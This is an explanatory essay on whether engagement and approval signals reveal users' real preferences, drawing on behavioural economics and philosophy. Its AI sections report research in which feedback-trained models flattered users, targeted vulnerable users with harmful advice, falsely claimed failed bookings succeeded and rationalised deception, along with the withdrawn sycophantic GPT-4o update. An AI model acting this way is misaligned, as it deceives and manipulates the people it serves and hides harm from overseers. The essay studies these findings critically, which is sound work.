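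Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. The mismatch was far larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. The same algorithm may therefore track one group's stated values better than another's.

### Paying to use the phone less

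Both audits rely on what people say, so a committed believer in revealed preference could dismiss them. An experiment on phone use is harder to dismiss because it compares people's behaviour with other behaviour of theirs. For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited around 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their screen time with an Android app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

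They offered people in one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that part of people's use is habit.

Another group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override immediately. Without being paid to do so, 89% used the feature, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. On the revealed-preference view, someone who spends an hour on Instagram wants to do so, but if she also pays for a tool that will stop her after half an hour, she wants to be stopped. An observer therefore has to decide which choice better reflects what she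 wants.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or about 48 minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. The estimated excess was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over a hundred minutes for 13%.

The results don't show that social media is bad for people overall. In the table above, an excess of 31% would correspond to a p of about 0.69, where the user's utility is still 2.75 out of a possible 5. The two models differ, so the comparison is loose, but Allcott and colleagues reach a similar view. They put the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of a *single* platform's benefit to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations,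 mostly through better concentration. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

The 31% could be too high for today's users, because the researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and the limits would probably have had less effect without this help. It could also be too low, because the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms.

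The experiment also casts doubt on one reassuring feature of Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Their user never does worse than zero, because she foresees how long she will stay and quits if it isn't worth it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the experiment, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. Suppose p is really 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.75. She opens the app expecting a utility of 2 and gets −4. A company that relies on users quitting to detect problems may not detect them for a long time.

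### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

People can also use a product they would rather be without for reasons other than impulse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real incentives. Economists usually measure a product's value by how much better off someone is with it than without it, assuming everyone else's use stays the same. By this measure, both platforms benefited the students. But a student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may miss out on their social life. When Bursztyn and colleagues also counted the harm each platform does to people who don't use it, its overall value was negative. In an earlier version of the paper, they report the same result and also find that large shares of active users would prefer each platform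 not to exist.

Each of these students may be making the best choice available to her, and isn't necessarily confused or weak-willed. Her choice shows that she prefers being on Instagram to being the only one who isn't, but not whether she prefers a world with Instagram to one without it, because nobody has offered her that choice.

In terms of the earlier model, the platform has lowered W, the value of doing something else. The user at p = 5/6 had a utility of 0 from visiting and was on the point of quitting. If her friends all move onto the platform and W falls from 1 to 0.8, her utility from visiting rises to 2, so she stays. The content hasn't improved, but her evenings away from the platform have got worse, and in the platform's data this will look like loyalty.

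Time limits and break reminders wouldn't help her much, since she isn't staying longer than she means to. She needs other people to leave too, and no change to her own feed can make that happen. This evidence comes from students and covers only two platforms, so it may not apply to products whose value doesn't depend on what one's friends are using. An assistant that helps someone plan a café is probably closer to that kind of product.

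### Is the considered self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the preferences of the considered self as the person's actual preferences, and impulse as an obstacle to them. Much of their result depends on this assumption. Their formula assigns no value to any item the user watches after her considered self has had enough, even if it makes her laugh.

Suppose each of these extra items gives her pleasure worth u. The second term then becomes (u − W)p/(1 − p). At p = 5/6, her utility is 0 if u is 0, as before, and 2.5 if u is 0.5. If u equals W, the extra items leave her no better or worse off, and her utility is 5 however moreish the content is. If u is larger than W, longer sessions make her better off, and the platform was right to pursue them. The model's conclusion therefore depends partly on how much an idle pleasure is worth. This is a judgement about what matters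 in life, and the platform cannot infer it from its logs because the session data are the same in every case.

There is a good case for setting u above zero. In the fictional meeting that Lyngs and colleagues wrote, one manager objects that people sometimes just want to indulge, and that it is disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an inferred ideal self. A person who plans her evening at breakfast may also underestimate how tired she will be by nine o'clock, and how welcome half an hour of silly videos will then be. Regret isn't decisive either, because, as another character in the dialogue points out, someone who regrets how she spent her time might have regretted the alternative even more.

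Kleinberg and colleagues accept some of this. They say it would be wrong to assume that every appeal to impulse makes people worse off, and they don't think a good host would ban crisps. Allcott and colleagues' survey supports them. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, so a company that treated all late-night scrolling as a lapse would be wrong about many of its users.

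Behaviour can even reveal to people something that they would not have said about themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending her series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A service that relied only on her stated interests might never have shown her these. Brown warns that such inferences can also be wrong, because users rarely know why they are shown particular content. In one of his invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. The system had actually recommended the content because of the neighbourhood she lived in.

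If impulses have some value, engagement is a better proxy than the table suggests, but it still doesn't reliably show what users want, because it can't distinguish an hour that someone enjoyed from one that she would have paid to avoid. A platform doesn't always have to decide whether a user's impulses or her reflective preferences should count when they conflict. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants set their own limits for each app, and those who were happy with their scrolling could leave the feature alone.

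## Do ratings and thumbs-up show what users want?

A company that distrusts clicks and viewing time can ask users what they thought. An *approval signal* is a rating, thumbs-up or comparison by which a user or a paid rater marks a response as good. It expresses a judgement, whereas viewing time may only show that the user was distracted. But people often give it within seconds of reading a reply. Companies also train their models on these judgements, so a mild bias in what people approve of can become a strong tendency in an assistant.

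### From a rating to a reward

A reward model, which predicts people's judgements of replies, often learns from comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the replies scores r_A and r_B, and developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices. The standard formula is

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

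Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply and 40% prefer a frank one. Under the formula, the flattering reply then scores about 0.4 higher. Each reinforcement learning update makes the higher-scoring kind of reply more likely. Unless developers stop training early or penalise drift from the original model, the assistant will eventually flatter nearly everyone, including people who would have preferred frankness.

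A thumbs-up comes from the user and rates a single reply, without comparing it to another. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies find this feedback attractive because it is free to collect, suits their commercial interests and promises more personal replies. When paid raters judge the replies, the model generally has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But users often tell the assistant about their jobs, worries and plans, so training on their ratings can teach the model what pleases particular kinds of users.

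Companies combine several signals when they train assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for its models, and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the trained assistant behaves.

### What a user cannot know yet

When the café owner rates system B's cheerful reply, she knows how it reads and whether it answered her question, but not whether she will run out of money in February. We can write the reply's value to her as N + L, where N is the value she can judge now and L is the value that comes later, and her rating reflects only N.

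How much this matters depends on how N and L are related. Suppose that, across the replies the assistant could send, L varies k times as much as N and has a correlation of ρ with it. If the relationship is linear, a reply that is one unit better on N is better overall, on average, by

1 + ρk.

If she asks for a spreadsheet formula that she can test at once, few of the consequences come later, so k is small and her approval is a good guide. With advice about quitting a job, the later consequences might vary four times as much as the pleasure of reading it (k = 4). For each extra unit of N, she then gains 0.6 if ρ is −0.1 but loses 1 if ρ is −0.5, and she breaks even at −0.25. When later consequences vary this much, even a fairly weak tendency for pleasing advice to turn out badly makes it harmful to maximise approval.

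Users also can't always see what the assistant has done. In one of Williams and colleagues' test cases, an assistant tries to book a trip and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant tells her the booking succeeded, she has good reason to press thumbs-up.

Asking users again later would only partly solve this. By February the café owner may have had hundreds of exchanges with the assistant, and her income will also have depended on the weather and the rent. Neither she nor the company could easily tell which reply was to blame.

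### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Early evidence that users' approval can mislead came from research on accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), led by Mrinank Sharma, studied sycophancy, models' tendency to give answers that users rate favourably instead of true ones. It provided some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this tendency. But Williams and colleagues noted a year later that it was still unclear how much sycophancy comes from this training and how much from the text that models first learn from.

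On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. The updated model was obviously sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

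The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures separating the effects, so the thumbs-up data probably contributed to the problem but may not have been its main cause.

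Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. If training makes a model too eager for approval, that fault is likely to improve its results on a test that measures approval.

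OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, concedes that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction should capture some consequences that an immediate rating misses, but not harm that users never notice or never connect with the assistant.

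### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the behaviour was obvious. The year before, Williams and colleagues had shown that training on thumbs-up ratings could also produce behaviour that is much harder to notice.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and retrained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

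When every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged therapy users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with political views, however extreme. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

Realistically, not all therapy users would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then varied the share who would. When only 2% were "gameable" in this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

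A company that looked only at average ratings would probably miss this. If the harmful replies raised approval among the gameable 2% of users from 20% to 90%, the overall approval rate would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on them than the original.

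The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

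Williams and colleagues also read the model's *reasoning traces*, the text it produced before each reply. The traces for harmful replies almost always included a justification based on the user's well-being, and quite often a proposal to deceive users for their own good. The researchers had trained this model to win approval, as system B's developers trained B, but its explanations would suit system C. A reader might conclude from them that the model had worked out what vulnerable people need, when its training had rewarded it only for getting a thumbs-up. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning traces can be an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer.

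No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in one of their settings unrealistic. The same training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave harmfully, so the result isn't limited to one small model. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The argument would apply to a product if even a small minority of its users rewarded replies that harm them.

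### Advice about quarrels

Real people seem to reward sycophantic replies, at least when they ask for advice about a quarrel. The best evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and compared this with people's responses. In one case, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said that if a park has no bins, you should take your rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted that the park had no bins.

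The headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of messages:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate here is 0% by construction.
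- On 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as lying or forging a signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

For the first and third sets, the rates count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the action. A typical model did so in roughly 29% of its replies to general requests and 22% of its replies to problematic statements. The models therefore endorsed bad behaviour about half the time when they took a clear position, but well under half the time overall.

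The study's human baselines are also open to dispute. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned them in a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Highly rated comments on Reddit may be blunter than what a friend would say. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. This weakens the claim that the models agree too much by a particular amount, but it doesn't affect the second part of the study, which tested what agreement does to people.

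That part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues set up the model either to take the participant's side or not to. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were on a seven-point scale when the reply was sycophantic.

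| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

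The sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, but people rated these replies more highly and trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

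This suggests that ρ in the earlier formula is negative for advice about quarrels, if making peace is good for the user. It often will be, but someone who decides not to apologise to a bullying relative may be better off. The real conflicts also had no agreed verdict, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn rather than criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. The experiments also measured intentions right after the exchange, and nobody checked whether the participants later made up.

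The models surveyed included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, so current assistants may agree with users more or less often. People's preference for agreeable replies seems less likely to have changed, since it doesn't come from the models.

### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look for a similar preference in the ratings that people give in everyday use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and one of his co-authors worked. By their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

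- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgements are not authentically her own
- her actions do not fit her values.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. An assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates the potential for distorted beliefs. An assistant that simply tells a user whether she is a good person when she asks creates the potential for distorted value judgements. If she has it write all her messages to her boyfriend and sends them unchanged, her actions may no longer express her values.

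Another Claude model rated each conversation for these risks on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. It rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe ratings for the other two risks were rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

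The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it wasn't merely due to people enjoying talking about relationships more than debugging code.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. People who seek reassurance may also give higher ratings in general. But the result agrees with the experiments in *Science*, in which participants were randomly assigned to receive the agreeable reply.

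The ratings of conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened are more revealing. When users had adopted false beliefs, which most of them still held, the share of thumbs-up was again above average. When users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values, it was well below average. The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified the second group by its expressions of regret, and people who regret an exchange will naturally rate it badly. Even so, the contrast suggests that ratings can expose harm only when users recognise it.

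Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push an assistant towards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into disempowering the user, generated 32 possible replies to each, and had a reward model choose the best from increasingly large samples. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering changed little as the samples grew. The thumbs-up data might have suggested a worse result, but the reward model still offered little protection.

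The test relies on another model to judge which replies are disempowering, and those judgements were noisy. The model sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well with this model might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

### Do some users want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may instead reflect a robust desire to defer. Deference isn't inherently wrong. Patients defer to doctors, and the researchers say deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. A woman who dreads writing to her former husband may ask an assistant to do it, and still be glad a year later. The study might flag her conversation as risky, but her thumbs-up would accurately reflect what she wanted.

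Much of what the researchers observed fits this explanation. Users usually asked for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they received, and few pushed back. But some who sent the assistant's messages regretted it immediately and said "it wasn't me".

A desire to defer can't explain the high ratings for distorted beliefs nearly as well. The most common cause of distorted beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant agrees with the user. If an assistant repeats a user's own suspicion back to her and she takes this as confirmation, she hasn't deferred to anyone else's judgement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", but if they wanted to defer to an impartial adviser, they didn't get one.

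The protests after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 are another, rougher test. The model had been available there since May 2024, so many of the protesters had probably used it for months and weren't just reacting to a pleasant reply. This is some evidence that people can still like a model long after they press thumbs-up. It is weaker evidence that they wanted flattery or someone to defer to, because OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version in April, and people may have missed the model's tone or the ways of working they had built around it.

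The protests also can't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it back. Users could be upset to lose the model because it had served them well or because they had come to depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the users who relied most heavily on Claude were often distressed at the thought of losing it. Long use may also have changed what the protesters approve of. Nor can we tell from the protests how many users agreed, because those content with the change had little reason to say anything.

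A company could learn more by asking the protesters again after a few weeks with a different model. It could also offer users a choice between an adviser that usually takes their side and one that often doesn't, and describe both honestly.

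## What are reflective preferences, and does every user have them?

Asking the protesters again after a few weeks would help only if their later answer deserved more weight than their first. The usual argument is that people have reflective preferences, which they would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, and that time helps bring these out. Philosophers and economists have defined reflective preferences in several ways, and which preferences count as a person's reflective ones can depend on the definition.

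### Four accounts of one late night

Ruth watches short videos in bed until about one in the morning on most weeknights, and she says she wishes she didn't.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished *first-order* desires, such as wanting to watch another video, from *second-order* desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Ruth has a second-order desire if she wants to act on some desire other than her desire to scroll. Brown, who builds on Frankfurt, describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. On this view, the desires a person endorses are the ones that are truly hers, even if she never acts on them.

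Ruth's remark may not express a second-order desire. If she just wants both sleep and videos, she has two conflicting first-order desires and perhaps no view about which to act on. A second-order desire can also rest on a mistake, such as a false belief that the screen is ruining her eyes. Frankfurt's account concerns how her desires relate to one another and doesn't require her to have the facts right.

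Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant information to mind vividly and repeatedly. Ruth might dwell on how tired she feels at work and how few of the videos she remembers. If her desire to scroll then fades, it was irrational. But her wish to stop has to pass the same test, and it may fade instead if she learns that she sleeps enough and that the wish came from an alarming magazine article.

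In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton adds a step by asking what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want. One of his examples is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

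The extra step matters because information can change a person too much. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, supposes that someone who knew everything in print would no longer want to read or learn. We could not infer from this whether she should read now, while she is still ignorant. Similarly, a Ruth who knew how every video ended would find them all dull. But she might still want the actual Ruth to watch for half an hour, because she knows Ruth gets no other rest during the day.

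The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote *Nudge* (2008) for people who arrange other people's choices, such as pension form designers and cafeteria managers. Thaler and Sunstein want to make the people choosing better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. With complete self-control, Ruth would stop whenever she judged it best, but this doesn't settle whether to use her judgement at breakfast or at midnight.

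| Account | What settles Ruth's case | When it would favour the scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she endorses being moved by her desire to scroll | She endorses it and merely dislikes being tired |
| Brandt | Which of her desires survive vivid, repeated attention to the facts | Her wish to stop fades once she learns that she sleeps enough |
| Railton | What a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want | The adviser knows that she gets no other rest |
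| Thaler and Sunstein | What she would choose without limits on attention, information, ability or self-control | She would choose the videos even with perfect self-control |

The last three accounts rely on what Ruth would want under better conditions, so they are useful to a system only if those conditions would lead her to a single answer.

### The rational agent inside the shell

Economists use the term *preference purification* for working out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They became interested in this because people's choices are often inconsistent. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could take home the same things. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't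 show which value is the mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification depends on a hidden and implausible picture of the mind. Their argument has seven steps:

1. People's choices often vary with things that seem irrelevant to their interests. For example, some cafeteria customers choose cake or fruit according to which is at the front of the counter.
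2. Purifiers treat this variation as error. Their standard is what each customer would choose without limits on attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. The purified preferences must not vary with context themselves. If they did, the cafeteria's director still wouldn't know where to put the cake.
4. These preferences are meant to be the customer's own judgements about what is good for her. They can't get their consistency by copying an objective ranking, as people's preferences among identical electricity supplies can copy the ranking by price.
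5. The consistency must therefore come from her own reasoning. She must be able to reason in a way that would rank her options identically in every context if nothing interfered.
6. Purifiers are therefore treating her as if a rational agent were trapped inside a psychological shell, which misinforms the agent, muddles its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions.
7. Purifiers don't explain how this inner agent reasons, and sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. There is therefore no general reason to believe that purified preferences exist.

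The argument rests on the claim that sound reasoning can leave options unranked. It doesn't accuse anyone of literally believing in an inner person. Infante and colleagues support the claim about reasoning with a thought experiment. Joe chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings, but also has flawless intelligence, memory and self-control, and knows every published fact. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but suppose this doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If someone insists that a rational being must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner can make up a ranking, but it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

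In a theory that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, the mind has a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues argue that System 2 evolved later and may mainly support System 1. If so, there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of preferences by itself, as it would have to if it were the inner agent.

The argument allows for ordinary mistakes, such as someone paying more than she needs to for the same electricity, or a café owner wrongly believing that her rent includes heating. The argument applies when a person has to weigh different goods against each other, such as health against pleasure or security against independence.

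Professionals sometimes have to act on inconsistent preferences. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's contradictory answers to an old survey. Infante and colleagues accept that the doctor may tidy up these answers to fit a model of decision-making, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. System C's developers could be equally modest about its estimate of what the café owner needs.

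### Hausman's reply and the two Joes

The paper had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman along with the economists, and he replied in the same journal. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so that Joe's choice of cake is a mistake. This conclusion is about Joe as a whole person, who can confirm or dispute it, and Hausman thinks it requires no inner agent.

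*'On the Econ within'*, the rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds detail to the example. Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too bound by their resolutions. When he isn't hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. To call one of these regrets his real view and the other a lapse, Hausman needs an account of correct reasoning. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the situation he is in when asked.

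Hausman had also suggested presenting people with their options in an unbiased way. The rejoinder points out that two apparently fair methods can conflict. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one in a direct comparison but put a higher price on the other.

The rejoinder depends on Joe's judgement changing with his situation, which is an empirical question. Researchers could ask Ruth whether she wants to stop scrolling at breakfast, in the early evening, at midnight with the phone in her hand, and on mornings after an early night. If she always says she wants to stop, Hausman's approach looks reasonable, and her preference can be explained without an inner agent. If her answer changes with the hour, her remark at breakfast expresses only one of several views she holds.

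### Coherence without an inner agent

Purification can also be defended without any claim about how people reason, by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A person is *procedurally* rational if she arrived at her attitudes by reasoning correctly. She is *structurally* rational if her beliefs, desires and intentions fit together, however she came to have them. The philosopher John Broome has developed the second idea in detail. Someone with contradictory beliefs is structurally irrational, but she could become coherent without reasoning, perhaps because a friend pointed out the contradiction.

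On this approach, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were structurally rational but otherwise as close as possible to her actual attitudes. Suppose Ruth intends to be well rested for work. She believes she must stop scrolling by midnight to manage this, and that stopping is up to her, but she intends to scroll until one. According to one of Broome's requirements, someone who intends an end and believes a means to it is necessary and up to her must also intend the means. Ruth would meet this requirement if she intended to stop by midnight instead of scrolling until one.

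She would also meet it if she gave up her intention to be well rested. Each repair changes one intention, so closeness to her actual attitudes may not show which is right. A defender can choose between them using common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that they usually do better with enough sleep. This fits an *evidential* view of welfare, on which preferences are good evidence of what is good for a person, but satisfying them isn't what makes it good. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that the evidential view does not justify preference purification. Even if purification is justified, using common knowledge this way makes the verdict depend on what is good for people in general, so it is no longer purely a claim about what Ruth would endorse.

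In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives a more general reason why coherence may not be enough. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people have complete and consistent preferences. It follows that someone with vague preferences ought to make them precise, but not that she ought to do so in one particular way. Thoma's example is a person who wants a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate door handle can't turn a tasteless flat into a tasteful one, so her desire has no exact boundary.

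Ruth's wish not to stay up "too late" seems to be vague in the same way. One more thirty-second video never turns a reasonable bedtime into a late one, which may be partly why she is still awake at 1 a.m. Perhaps she should draw a line somewhere, but logic and her own desires may not determine whether it should be at 11:40 or 12:10. A system that locked her phone at 11:40 would be choosing a line for her, and its developers couldn't truthfully claim that it had discovered one she already had.

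### Leaving some preferences unsettled

Sugden, one of the critics of purification, would stop ranking outcomes by people's preferences altogether. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes an *opportunity criterion*, under which a person is better off if she can choose everything she could before and something else as well. He addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner who looks after them. Citizens who know their choices are sometimes inconsistent may still want others to respect those choices.

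By this criterion, an app improves Ruth's position if it adds an optional bedtime reminder and leaves everything else as it was. If the app replaces its endless feed with a ten-minute digest, the criterion can't rank the two versions, because neither includes all the other's options. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use are also a problem for this criterion. A limit that users can't override gives them an extra option in the afternoon but takes one away at midnight, and most participants who could set limits did so.

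Thoma shares Sugden's wish to defer to people's own views of their interests, but thinks his criticism doesn't justify as radical a change as he proposes. She sees a dilemma for purifiers. If the purified preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is clearly not always true. If they are only preferences she would have in other circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as hers. Thoma avoids the dilemma by starting from a person's underlying desires and commitments, without assuming that these add up to a complete ranking.

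She defends a two-step method that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed. The first step is to discard choices that are clearly mistakes. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid mince pies because she doesn't know that they contain no meat, so that choice shouldn't count. The second step is to rank option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If someone never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, the method counts the other snacks as better for her. If she takes chocolate on some days and a banana on others, depending only on which is at the front, the method leaves them unranked.

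A company that used this method would correct clear mistakes, follow its users' consistent choices and leave everything else to them. But it would have nothing to recommend in many cases where people feel torn and might welcome advice. It could still give them relevant facts without claiming to know which option they really preferred.

### Why reflection can give several answers

More thought may not settle the remaining cases, because the outcome can depend on the order in which a person considers the options. Thoma's 2026 paper describes someone comparing three flats. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger still and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closest to nature. Suppose she compares two flats and then compares the winner with the third. She ends up with whichever flat she considers last, although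 she has the same information whatever the order. If she starts with C and D, for example, she chooses D and then prefers E to it.

Careful experts can face a similar problem. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, considered two pairs of gambles:

- In the first pair, he could have $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000.
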